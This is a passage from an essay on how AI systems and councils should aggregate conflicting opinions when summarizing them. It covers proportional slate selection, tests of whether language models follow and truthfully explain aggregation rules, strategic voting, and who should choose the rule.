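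| Score | Unrepresented | Unrepresented with the requirement | Questions that met it anyway | Price of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Bridging | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
| Text qualities | 4% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.18 |

The price is the total score without the requirement divided by the total score with it, so bridging lost about 6 percent. In theory the price for bridging can be as high as $k$, here 8. If people fall into $\gamma$ groups, and the members of each approve some comment in common, the price is at most

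$$\frac{k}{k - \gamma},$$

which is 1.6 for three groups. It was so low in practice because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy justified representation, which left at least six places for bridging. A designer can therefore have most of both. But those six places carry no guarantee of proportionality, which is the weakness that the balanced condition addresses.

The success of the text software is surprising because it doesn't use data on who approves what. Participants vote on only a few comments each, so most of the approvals were Remesh's predictions. Revel and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that these predictions may favour longer texts, as the software does.

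*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It uses six questions from the same Remesh data, with 105 to 307 participants each. It compares approvals, bridging, plain and balanced justified representation, and a rule that seeks the greatest variety of opinions. It also adds a new rule, DiverseBJR, which aims for balanced representation while avoiding near-duplicate opinions. On two controversial questions, five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20 percent of participants without any they approved of. On the other four, random choice left out fewer than 5 percent, so there was little for any rule to improve.

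On the controversial questions, DiverseBJR usually left out the fewest people when the slate had two or three opinions. Selecting by approvals did no better than random choice and sometimes worse, since the most popular opinions tend to resemble each other and please the same people. Bridging did consistently better than approvals but usually worse than the proportional rules. It was best at finding a single opinion that every political group could accept, as its formula would suggest. On somewhat longer slates, the variety rule sometimes did better than both plain and balanced justified representation, and no rule was best on every measure.

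Hafid and colleagues repeated the test, without bridging, on 174 groups of five from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, where people had voted on every opinion in their group. The proportional rules again reduced the number of unrepresented people quickly, although selecting by approvals did best for a slate of one.

Counting approvals doesn't show how people feel about the result. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which a nationally representative sample of participants judged how well summaries represented their concerns. A method inspired by social choice theory consistently did better than Polis's own methods.

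### Division, false claims and delay

A list of opposed statements may make a group look more divided than it is, as Koehler's opposed excerpts did. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, working on a common statement brought people closer together, and a slate may do less of this. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* argues, by contrast, that seeing the groups helps people better understand where others stand and where they agree. None of this evidence shows whether slates harden views over time.

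Balanced justified representation removes part of the problem. On Koehler's carbon tax question, it would not guarantee a place to the 2 percent of economists who disagreed unless the slate had at least 50 statements. But it can still leave out common ground, as when the slate of two omits S2, which nine of the ten residents rate at 7 or 8. A designer who wants the council to see such a statement has to reserve a place for it, much as Revel and colleagues combined bridging with representation.

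Proportional rules also don't depend on whether a statement is true. If a fifth of the participants share a false belief and approve only statements that repeat it, a slate of five has to include one. Small fringe groups don't get a statement. In the abortion trial, the largest group with a complaint was five people who wanted to criminalize abortion in all cases, a quarter of the number they needed. PROSE requires far fewer people. In a group of 80 with 160 words, two like-minded people control four words, enough for a slogan. Organized campaigns could exploit either system by signing up supporters.

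Bridging blocks claims that only one side believes, whether they are true or false. In a report on opinion, it is probably better to include a false claim, with the number of people who believe it and a correction beside it, because a council cannot respond to a widespread false belief it never hears about.

The complaint about delay is largely correct. A council that receives three statements for closure, one for a delivery slot and one for a study still has to decide, and it will apply its own aggregation rule, perhaps without noticing. Boehmer and colleagues accept this and intend PROSE at most to inform decisions, not automate them. That is reasonable when the council, rather than the software, has the authority to decide. Residents who must act together would need a further step, such as a vote on the slate.

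Some decisions can be divided, however, and a proportional slate can settle those. Boehmer and colleagues note that their mathematics also works when the budget is money and the "statements" are city projects, although they judged that GPT-4o could not invent suitable projects. If the street had £100,000 to spend, bloc A would control £60,000, the shopkeepers would control £30,000, and C would have £10,000, perhaps for a parking bay near the front door.

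## The assistant states its rule

One proposal is that the assistant should state its rule next to the summary, whether the rule is built in or someone else chose it, so that readers can take the rule into account and object to it.

Suppose the council receives S2, closure with a morning slot for deliveries. A councillor may assume that everybody on the street can live with it. If the summary adds that S2 had the highest total rating, the councillor can see that one resident could still be very unhappy with it, and can ask whether anyone is. C, who rated S2 at 1, can object that the council added up the ratings and ignored who was worst off. That objection is harder to dismiss than a complaint that the summary feels unfair.

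Openness also exposes mistakes. Suppose the system estimated the ratings from written comments and gave each shopkeeper a 4 for S2 instead of the correct 7. The total for S2 would fall from 70 to 61, and S1 would win with 63. A shopkeeper who saw the 4 would notice the error.

The weakest part of the case for stating the rule is the hope that readers will correct for it. Koehler told his participants how he had picked the film reviews he showed them, and the reviews still swayed their estimates. Readers can also object to the rule, but the people who chose it usually decide whether to change it.

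### What a disclosure could look like

The shortest disclosure names the rule:

> We recommend closing the street to cars, with a morning slot for deliveries. Ten residents rated three proposals from 0 to 10, and this one had the highest total.

This costs one sentence, but readers cannot tell from it whether the choice of rule made any difference. A fuller disclosure shows what other rules would have produced:

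> We recommend the proposal with the highest total rating. Under majority rule, we would have recommended full closure, which six of the ten residents prefer to both alternatives. If we had picked the proposal whose lowest rating is highest, we would have recommended a request for further study.

The models in Du's audit gave users this kind of comparison almost every time when users had kept the choice of rule for themselves. If all the rules agree, the writer can say so in one sentence, and readers can stop worrying about which rule was used. But a writer can still mislead readers by choosing which rules to compare. In the street example, the highest total, the Nash product and Borda's method all select S2. A writer who wanted S2 could truthfully report that three different methods favoured it, and leave out majority rule and maximin.

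The most complete disclosure publishes the ratings themselves:

> | Proposal | Ratings, with residents in the same order in each row | Total |
> |---|---|---|
> | Full closure | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 63 |
> | Closure with delivery slot | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 70 |
> | Further study | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50 |
>
> Every resident's rating had the same weight.

Anyone can use this table to apply any rule, including one the council never considered. If the system had given some residents more weight because they had more at stake, the weights would belong in the table too.

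Including the table reduces privacy, because everybody on the street will guess who gave the 0 even though it contains no names. Shuffling the order within each row would hide a little more, but then readers could not always work out how many people prefer one proposal to another, which they need for majority rule. In a consultation with thousands of participants, a single row reveals less, though few readers will look at the table.

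### Can readers believe the statement?

If a fixed formula selects the summary, the system's operators can report that formula. An ordinary chatbot produces a recommendation and an explanation in the same response, and the explanation may not describe how the chatbot reached the recommendation.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, compared the two. They used four small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. They generated 1,500 groups of four people, with random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 items. Without specifying a rule, they asked each model to return a top ten for the group and explain its procedure to someone who knew nothing about recommender systems.

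The researchers then compared each top ten with the lists that four rules would have produced. Their measure gives 1 for a perfect match and more credit for getting the highest places right. These are the averages for 50 items:

| Model | Highest total | Highest single rating | Most ratings above a threshold | Highest minimum (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
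| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemma | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Phi | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Random list | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Llama, Mistral and Phi came closest to the utilitarian rule. With 25 items, Gemma came closest to a rule that favors the items with the highest single rating (0.95 against 0.91). With 75 items, its lists matched both rules equally well. The differences between columns are modest, partly because an item with a high total often also has a high single rating.

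The researchers sorted the explanations by keyword and checked 100 of them by hand. The next table gives the percentage of explanations that mentioned each criterion, first with 25 items and then with 75. An explanation could mention more than one criterion.

| Model | Average rating | Undefined popularity | Similarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21 → 74 | 76 → 23 | 26 → 75 | 15 → 6 |
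| Mistral | 67 → 78 | 25 → 22 | 1 → 1 | 11 → 64 |
| Gemma | 74 → 79 | 24 → 18 | 5 → 1 | 27 → 26 |
| Phi | 97 → 94 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 1 | 28 → 46 |

Averaging accurately describes the utilitarian rule here, since everyone rated every item. "Undefined popularity" covers explanations such as "I recommended the most popular items", which would fit any of the four rules. A resident in C's position could not object to such an explanation, because it omits what the model counted.

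The mentions of diversity are stranger, because the items had numbers instead of names and no descriptions, so a list could be diverse only in its pattern of ratings. The models may have mixed several criteria, as the researchers suggest, in which case some of these claims may be partly true. The models may also have mentioned diversity just because it is common in explanations of recommendations.

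Gemma shows the clearest mismatch between explanations and lists. With 25 items, about three quarters of its explanations mentioned averaging, but its lists better fitted a rule based on the highest single rating. Llama's explanations became more specific as the task grew, but they also became a less reliable guide to its lists. When the number of items rose from 25 to 75, averaging appeared in three times as many explanations, while the lists' match with the utilitarian list fell from about 76 percent to about 61 percent of the way from random to perfect.

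The explanations were also similar whether group members had similar or very different tastes. In both kinds of group, 56 percent of Llama's explanations mentioned popularity without defining it. Readers most need a clear rule when a group disagrees, but the models didn't explain their rule more clearly in those cases.

These results compare averages, so they don't show how many individual explanations were false. The models are also small and old. In a sample case that Du prints, three newer models were allowed to choose the rule, and each gave a reason that fits its choice. GPT and Qwen picked the option with the highest total and cited combined preference, while Claude picked the one with the highest minimum and cited that minimum. This is encouraging, but it is one case with five options, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the choices.

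### Can a model carry out a stated rule?

One way to make the statement true is to choose the rule first and tell the model to follow it. The statement then fails only if the model makes a mistake. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, measured how often that happens. They created 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people, with 5 to 50 items each, and described one of the same four rules to the model in ordinary language. Phi-4 found a correct winner in 83 percent of cases, Mistral in 73 percent, and Llama and Gemma in 56 percent. (Mistral and Gemma were older versions than in the other study.)

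Accuracy across the models was 82 percent for the highest single rating, 69 percent for the most ratings above a threshold, 62 percent for the highest total and 58 percent for maximin. Any tied winner counted as correct, which should have made maximin easier because it often produces ties among many options in large groups, but it still came last. An official who told one of these models to use maximin to protect the least satisfied could not have assumed that it had done so.

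Phi was nearly perfect up to 80 ratings, and all four models declined from 100 ratings onwards. The researchers then tried to improve Phi's results on groups with 50 items. Asking for an explanation raised its accuracy only from 57 to 59 percent, so having to explain the rule did not do much to make the model follow it. Replacing the item numbers with film titles lowered accuracy to 53 percent. Three worked examples helped far more and raised it to 85 percent. The layout of the ratings mattered too:

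| Ratings | Grouped by item | Grouped by person | Grouped by item, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 93% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 92% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 71% |

All of these rules apply to one item at a time, so it probably helps to have an item's ratings side by side. Consultation responses are usually grouped by person instead, because each person sends one comment covering several proposals.

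Du's newer models followed named rules without error, but each case had only ten ratings, a size Phi already handled well in 2025. The result doesn't show how the newer models would handle larger groups. The street's three statements require 30 ratings, and the Habermas Machine, with five people and 16 drafts, works with 80. A consultation with 300 comments and 16 drafts would need 4,800 predicted ratings, twelve times the largest case in the 2025 study. Current models may manage more than Phi did, but an ordinary program can add up 4,800 numbers without error, so nobody needs to rely on a model to do it.

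### Do readers understand it?

A true statement of the rule is of little use if readers can't work out what follows from it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested whether people can do this in a randomized trial with 271 participants. Each participant saw imaginary groups of five friends who had rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5. Four of the friends had similar tastes and one did not. A system recommended the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one chosen by maximin, or the one with the most ratings above 3. Each participant saw only one of these rules.

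A third of the participants got no explanation. Another third read a one-sentence explanation, for example that the restaurant "achieves the highest total rating". The rest got the sentence and a bar chart of the ratings. After six practice rounds, everyone answered six questions. In two they predicted the recommendation for a new group, in two they identified which change would alter a recommendation, and in two they judged whether a recommendation was correct. They also rated their own understanding.

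| Share of correct answers | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the recommendation | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Find a change that alters it | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Spot an error | 82% | 91% | 84% |

The sentence group did slightly better on every task, but the overall differences were small enough to be due to chance. Self-rated understanding did not differ reliably either. The trial had about 30 people in each combination of rule and explanation, and the researchers had planned it to detect moderate effects, so it could have missed a small benefit from the sentence. Adding the chart to the sentence had no apparent benefit.

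The choice of rule had a clearer effect. Compared with people who saw the threshold rule, those who saw maximin answered more questions correctly, and those who saw the highest total were more confident that they understood. A council that plans to explain its rule therefore has some reason to pick one that is easy to explain.

Stating the rule may still be useful. Everyone in the trial, including the group without explanations, saw the complete ratings and six examples of the system's recommendations. They already had the fullest kind of disclosure and could work out much of the rule for themselves. A councillor who reads a one-page summary doesn't have those ratings, and the trial doesn't show how much a sentence about the rule would help that reader.

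The wording may also have limited the sentence's effect. For maximin, it said that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant. That describes the rule's aim, not its procedure, and it can be false, because the restaurant with the highest minimum rating might still have a minimum of 1. This was particularly possible here, since the imaginary friends had already been to the system's first three choices. "We looked at each restaurant's lowest rating and picked the restaurant where it was highest" is duller, but readers could use it to check the result.

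The questions about changes were the hardest. Participants spent nearly two minutes on each, about twice as long as on a prediction, and got barely half of them right. This supports telling readers what other rules would have produced instead of leaving them to work it out. The support is indirect because the trial asked about changes to the friends' ratings, not to the rule.

### Separating the rule from the writing

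An ordinary program can remedy both false explanations and faulty sums by applying the rule and recording the result, leaving the language model only to write it up. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, built a restaurant recommender that partly follows this design. A program first calculates what six rules would recommend, and a language model then judges the candidates. The calculation leaves a record of what each rule would have produced, which a comparative disclosure needs.

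For written opinions, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, propose a similar division of labour. They tested it on 914 films with about 94 short reviews each:

1. A language model reads each review and notes whether the critic liked the plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and the film as a whole.
2. A formula merges these notes into one verdict on each of the seven aspects.
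3. A language model turns the seven verdicts into a paragraph, without seeing the reviews.

For comparison, the researchers gave models all the reviews and asked for a summary directly. GPT-4.1 then graded the summaries out of 10. The table shows the grades for expressing disagreement and for conveying how common each opinion was.

| Model | Disagreement, direct | Disagreement, merged first | How common, direct | How common, merged first |
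|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

Merging first greatly improved the two Llama models' summaries, made little difference to Qwen's and made GPT-5's worse on both measures. Aghaebe and colleagues stress that it made the results much more even across models. Some of Llama's gain has little to do with disagreement, however, because seven short verdicts are an easier input than a pile of reviews. In the paper's example, both Llama models responded to the reviews with programming instructions or code instead of a summary.

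The formula itself deserves a closer look. Write $c_{ij} = 1$ if critic $i$ liked aspect $j$ and $0$ if not, and let $w_j$ be the merged verdict on that aspect. The program selects the verdicts that minimize the total disagreement with the critics:

$$D(w) = \sum_i \sum_j |w_j - c_{ij}|.$$

Nothing in this sum links one aspect to another, so the program can minimize it one aspect at a time. A positive verdict on pacing adds one point for every critic who disliked the pacing, and a negative verdict adds one point for every critic who liked it. The verdict that adds fewer points is the one most critics share, so the method amounts to seven majority votes, with a value of one half for ties.

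Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as a compromise that avoids collapsing disagreement by majority vote. This description is wrong, as readers can tell from the formula in the appendix. People can misdescribe a rule just as chatbots can, which is a good reason to publish the procedure as well as a description of it.

Majority votes also discard the disagreement that the method is meant to preserve. If 48 of 94 critics liked the pacing, the writing model receives the same verdict as if all 94 had. This makes the high grades for disagreement puzzling. Several of the printed summaries contrast strong visuals with a weak script, and the grader may have given credit for that, although it is a contrast between aspects rather than between critics. Passing the counts to the writing model along with the verdicts would be a simple fix.

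Because the rule is a separate step, a designer can also replace it without changing anything else. Suppose the program codes the street's opinions as answers to two questions: should the street be closed, and should vehicles be let in for morning deliveries? Bloc A answers yes and no, the shopkeepers answer yes to both, and bloc C answers no and yes. The table shows how far each possible result is from the residents' answers, counting one point for each answer that differs.

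| Result | Total distance | Largest distance for any resident |
|---|---|---|
| Close, no deliveries (S1) | 5 | 2 |
| Close, morning deliveries (S2) | 7 | 1 |
| Stay open, no delivery slot | 13 | 2 |
| Stay open, delivery slot | 15 | 2 |

Minimizing the total distance selects S1, and minimizing the largest distance, a form of maximin, selects S2. Anyone with the table can check both results. The study that C would prefer doesn't appear because neither question mentions it. Whoever writes the questions limits the possible answers, and naming the rule would not reveal this limit.

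Readers also still have to trust the first step, in which a language model classifies a review as positive or not about the pacing, or a resident's complaint about vans as a no to deliveries or not. Publishing the coded answers would let residents correct their own.

### Does a known rule invite gaming?

The usual objection to disclosing the rule is that people who know it will adjust what they say to get the result they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that almost every voting rule is open to this. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) gives a version for rules that pick a single winner from rankings of three or more options. If such a rule never selects an option when everybody prefers another, and no person's favourite always wins, then for at least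 one combination of rankings somebody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. A broader theorem by Gibbard also covers ratings.

On the street, one person can change which statement wins. Under the utilitarian rule, S2 beats S1 by 70 to 63. But a member of bloc A who prefers S1 can rate S2 at 0 instead of 8, which lowers S2's total to 62 and makes S1 the winner.

If the shopkeepers respond the same way, rating S2 at 10 and S1 at 0, S2 leads again by 71 to 60. If all ten residents end up giving their favourite a 10 and everything else a 0, the totals are 60 for S1, 30 for S2 and 10 for S3. The utilitarian rule then only counts favourites and loses the information about strength of feeling that was its main advantage over voting.

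Maximin is at least as easy to manipulate. It selects S3, which everyone rates 5. But if any one of the nine residents who prefer S2 rates S3 at 0, S2 has the highest minimum, 1, and is selected instead. One other resident's exaggeration can therefore defeat the rule that was supposed to protect C. C can retaliate by rating S2 at 0, but then all three statements have a minimum of 0 and the rule selects none of them.

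Majority rule is harder to manipulate here. Six residents want S1 most, so the other four can't change the result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem shows only that each rule fails in some profile. When opinions fall along a line, as the residents' opinions do, majority rule gives people no reason to lie. A council that expects a heated consultation could reasonably count this in favour of majority rule.

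When the group is small and the other votes are known, a computer can easily find a false ballot that improves a voter's result. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, built 600 elections with five voters to test whether language models can find such ballots. Their program finds all of them by trying each of the 120 possible rankings of five options. In the half of the elections where a false ballot could help, a random ballot improved the voter's result 22 percent of the time. The figure was 13 percent under Borda's method and 30 percent under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. The paper contains no results for language models yet.

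All these calculations require the other people's ratings as well as the rule, so a council can announce the rule in advance and keep the ratings private until the consultation closes. Publishing the ratings afterwards lets anyone check the result when it is too late to manipulate it. Systems with several rounds need more care. If the Habermas Machine published the first rankings before the second vote, participants would know exactly whom they had to outvote.

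Some people would go further and keep the rule secret too. Holliday and Pacuit make the best case for this. They study a voter who knows how everyone else has voted but not which of several reasonable rules will apply. A lie that helps under one rule may backfire under another, and they find cases where this uncertainty reduces or removes the incentive to lie. Their example is a hiring committee whose chair doesn't tell the members which rule will count their rankings. The chair must choose the rule before seeing the votes, and can reveal it afterwards to explain the result.

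How well this works depends on which rules are possible and how cautious the voter is. Suppose residents know only that the council will use either the utilitarian rule or maximin. The member of bloc A who falsely rates S2 at 0 gets S1 under the utilitarian rule, while under maximin S3 wins with or without the lie. The lie might help and cannot hurt, which Holliday and Pacuit call safe manipulation. The uncertainty would deter only a resident who won't lie unless it is certain to help.

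A secret rule also becomes easier to infer over time. If the council publishes the ratings with the winning statement, a single result such as S2 rules out both majority rule and maximin, and a few more consultations would narrow the possibilities further. Even without that evidence, residents can guess that any system that estimates how strongly people feel will give more weight to strong language than to mild language. They may well exaggerate anyway, as people do in letters to councils that use no formula.

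The council could instead use a random draw, which doesn't depend on secrecy. If it picks one resident by lot and adopts that person's favourite, nobody can gain by naming a false favourite. On this street, S1 would have a 60 percent chance, S2 30 percent and S3 10 percent, in proportion to their support. But the council would again have to explain a random draw to C, as with Blair and Larson's lottery over statements.

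The chair of a hiring committee can keep the aggregation rule secret for an afternoon, but a council that uses the same software every month would have to keep it from residents while its staff and the software company knew it. Any resident with a friend among those people would have an advantage over other residents.

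## The people concerned choose the rule

Publishing a rule lets people object to it, but someone else still picks it. On the democratic view, the people concerned should pick it themselves. On the street, majority rule selects bloc A's favourite statement, the utilitarian rule selects the shopkeepers' favourite, and maximin selects C's. Whoever chooses the rule therefore decides how much influence each resident has, and residents can reasonably want a say in that. Du calls the right to make this choice "aggregation-rule authority" and separates it from the skill of applying a rule correctly. A chatbot may add up the residents' ratings perfectly and still lack the right to decide that adding them up is the rule the street should use.

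The same question comes up when companies train language models on human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that this training already combines conflicting judgments, and that some standard versions implicitly use Borda's method. They want developers to combine these judgments explicitly, with a named function that turns many people's rankings into one, and they expect the result to be fairer and more widely accepted. But they don't settle who should choose the function. A more recent survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), describes alignment as the task of finding fair principles for including people's different values. It also leaves open who decides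 that a principle is fair.

### Three candidates for "the user"

Saying that the user should choose the aggregation rule leaves open who the user is. It could be the person who requests the summary, the people whose views it summarizes, or an outside authority such as a regulator.

Suppose a manager pastes seven colleagues' comments about office attendance into a chatbot and asks what the team wants. Four colleagues mildly prefer the office. The other three have long commutes and strongly prefer to work from home. If everyone had rated the options from 0 to 10, the ratings might look like this:

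| Option | Each of the four | Each of the three | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office every day | 6 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Mixed week | 5 | 6 | 38 | 5 |
| Home every day | 3 | 10 | 42 | 3 |

The manager can get any of the three results by asking an innocent-sounding question. "What do most of them prefer?" leads to the office, "What would make the team happiest overall?" leads to home, and "What could everybody live with?" leads to a mixed week. A manager who wants full attendance can ask the first question and send the team an accurate answer. Structured deferral would make this easier, because the manager would see all three results first.

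The manager has some claim to choose the rule. If the decision is the manager's to make and the summary is a private briefing, the manager can ask for whatever information seems useful. The claim is much weaker when the summary goes out as "the team's view", because the manager's preference then appears to have the backing of seven people, three of whom would hate the result.

The team is the better candidate to choose the rule for a text written in its name, but that leaves open who belongs to the team. Conitzer and colleagues start from the "stakeholder population", everyone an AI system will affect. In the street example, that could include delivery drivers and people on the next road, who would get the diverted traffic, although none of them commented. When asking everyone is impractical, Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a representative sample, relying on elected representatives,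 or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children would need someone to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether everyone's input should have equal weight when some evaluators have more experience, but leave that open too.

An outside authority is less likely to have a favourite among the team's three options. Similarly, electoral law can bind a government that would gain from different rules. A regulator can require whoever requests a summary to announce the rule beforehand, but as an outsider it is unlikely to know whether this team would rather protect its commuters or follow its majority.

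### A vote on the rule needs a rule

To choose a rule, the team has to combine its members' views about rules, and that also requires a rule. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem about constitutions in 1962. They wrote that once a society has a rule for making constitutional choices, it faces the same problem again: "How is the rule itself chosen?"

Suppose the residents of the street care only about results, so each of them rates a rule exactly as they rate the statement it would select. Each rule then selects itself. Majority rule selects majority rule because six of the ten residents prefer its result, the utilitarian rule selects the utilitarian rule because its result has the highest total rating, and maximin selects maximin. If the residents go up another level and choose a rule for choosing the rule, they get the same three-way split, and the same happens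 at every level above that.

Researchers tend to stop the regress without much discussion. According to *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), the few papers that directly combine people's own decision rules default to averaging the numbers that describe those rules. Averaging can let one person decide the outcome. In Bakker and colleagues' formula, a single number $a$ sets the priority for the worse-off, and on the street the winner changes from S2 to S3 near $a = 1.8$. Suppose nine residents choose 0 and C chooses 20. The average is 2, so S3 wins and C overrules the other nine. The median is 0, so S2 wins. Someone would still have to decide to use the median, but Conitzer and colleagues give a general reason to prefer it in such cases: people who only want the final number to be close to their own cannot gain by exaggerating.

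The regress is a problem for the other proposals too. A company that builds in a rule chose it by some procedure, perhaps a vote of its engineers or an order from its chief executive, and one can ask who chose that procedure. So the regress gives no reason to prefer the designer's choice to the residents'. It could still mean that the residents' choice is arbitrary or unstable, and theorists have studied both possibilities.

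### Rules that survive their own use

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules a group would keep if it could use them to replace themselves. They consider votes on a single proposal for change, and a rule is just the number of votes $s$ that the proposal needs. Each person has some probability of supporting future proposals and prefers the threshold that will most often give the result he or she wants. If $U_i(s)$ is how well person $i$ expects to do under threshold $s$, the rule is self-stable when

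$$|\{i : U_i(s') > U_i(s)\}| < s \quad \text{for every } s' \neq s.$$

In words, no alternative has enough supporters to win a vote under the present rule.

Their first example happens to fit the street, with one group of six people, bloc A, and another of four. Each member of bloc A supports any given change with probability 0.99, and each of the other four with probability 0.01. If exactly three people support a proposal, they almost certainly all come from bloc A, but each of its members has slightly less than an even chance of being among them, so they would rather the proposal failed. With four supporters, the chance is nearly two thirds, so they would rather it passed. Bloc A therefore wants a threshold of four votes. By the same reasoning, the other residents want eight.

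| Votes needed | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 | The other four residents have enough votes to raise it |
| 5 or 6 | Bloc A has enough votes to lower it to 4 |
| 7 or 8 | Bloc A wants to lower it but has only six votes |

Everyone wants to raise a threshold below four votes or lower one above eight. A lasting majority would replace ordinary majority rule, which needs six votes here, with a rule that suits that majority even better. The stable thresholds are hardly fairer. If seven votes were needed, bloc A would pass fewer than one proposal in twenty, because it would need votes from people who almost never support it.

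Some groups have no stable threshold. In Barberà and Jackson's second example, three of the five voters each support change half the time, the fourth three times in eight, and the fifth three times in sixteen. The first three want a threshold of two votes, the fourth wants three, and the fifth wants four. If the threshold is three, the first three voters lower it to two. But then two votes are enough to change the rule, and the other two voters raise it again.

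The result is much better when everyone is equally likely to support change. They then all want majority rule, even if they are all very conservative, because each person is more likely to be on the larger side however the group splits.

A group can also protect a rule by making it harder to change than to use. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is stable in every group if changing the rule requires unanimity. California's rule for school bonds was easier to change than to use. Until 2000, a bond needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition to change that threshold needed only a majority. Voters lowered the threshold to 55 percent that year with a proposition that got 53.4 percent.

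These results limit the democratic position but do not defeat it. They assume a choice between two options, with equal votes and equal stakes, while a summary can take many forms. Barberà and Jackson say they are studying which rules last, not which are best. Their work suggests that a group with permanent blocs shouldn't leave its rule open to repeated votes by simple majority, and that a group with shifting alliances faces less risk from such votes.

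### Rules that choose themselves

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, set a harder test for rules that select one winner from any number of options. People rank the available rules by the results those rules would produce, and a rule passes if it selects itself when applied to those rankings. A universally self-selective rule must pass for every profile of preferences and against every finite set of rival rules.

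Borda's method fails in the street example because residents who used it to choose between itself and a dictatorship could choose the dictatorship. Borda's method selects S2, while a dictatorship in which one member of bloc A always decides selects S1. Six residents prefer S1 to S2, so they prefer the dictatorship to Borda's method. With only two options, Borda's method picks the one with more first places, which here is the dictatorship. Koray and Slinko give a similar example with three voters in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*.

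Koray proved that this weakness is general. When there are three or more options, a rule that treats all options alike and selects any option everyone ranks first is universally self-selective if and only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship passes because the dictator always likes the result of their own rule best. Koray also showed that a rule of this kind is universally self-selective exactly when it meets two familiar conditions: nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and the choice between x and y does not depend on other options. The theorem is thus another way to reach the conclusions of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite.

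This would be a serious problem for anyone who thought a legitimate rule must be able to justify itself against every possible rival, but few democrats need to think that. Koray and Slinko observe that the test makes a rule compete with rivals no society would consider. They therefore tried a milder version in which only efficient rules compete, meaning rules that never select an option when everyone prefers another. Besides dictatorship, the only rules that survive are those that pick out one person and select whichever efficient option that person likes least. If that person were C, the street would get S1.

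Passing the test for one particular group also proves little, because competing rules may pass it too. Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters for whom four common voting methods select four different winners, and each method also selects itself. The same is true of the three rules in the street example.

The theorem also assumes that people know one another's preferences and judge rules only by their results. Koray and Slinko mention work by the theorist Nicolas Houy in which people value procedures for their own sake. For example, a shopkeeper who wants delivery slots may well refuse to live under a dictator who wants them too. If enough people care about procedure, a group can agree on a rule even if many of them expect to lose under it.

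### When the regress stops by itself

Suzuki and Horita take a more hopeful approach and ask whether going up another level eventually stops making a difference. They call it convergence when every available rule at some level leads to the same final result, so the group can stop there.

The street shows how this works if residents consider only three methods based on rankings: most first places, Borda's method, and fewest last places.

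1. Applied to the statements, most first places selects S1. The other two methods select S2.
2. Residents now rank the three methods by their results. Bloc A puts most first places on top and the other four residents put it last. Everybody is indifferent between the other two methods, so suppose that each side splits evenly over their order. Most first places selects itself, with six votes. Borda's method selects it too, by 22 points to 19 for each of the others. Fewest last places selects one of the methods that lead to S2. Two of the three methods now lead to S1.
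3. Residents rank the methods again, this time as ways of choosing a method. Bloc A prefers the two that lead to S1, and if its members all put the same one first, all three methods lead to S1.

For a very large group with three options, where every ranking is equally likely, the regress can converge in this way about 98 percent of the time. In more than half of these cases, however, the three methods agree from the start, so the regress has no disagreement to settle. In the remaining roughly 2 percent, the three methods select three different options and the regress never ends. The same happens in the street example with majority rule, the utilitarian rule and maximin.

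Convergence also requires people to break ties between equally good methods in a way that leads to agreement, as in the steps above. It isn't neutral, either. Two of the three methods first selected S2, but the regress ended at S1, which more residents prefer. A group can often stop arguing about procedure this way, but a minority may dislike the result.

Groups usually have some accepted way of settling things already, such as a council's standing orders, so the regress rarely goes past one step. The harder problem is that the people who choose the rule often know whom it will favour.

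### Agreeing before the comments arrive

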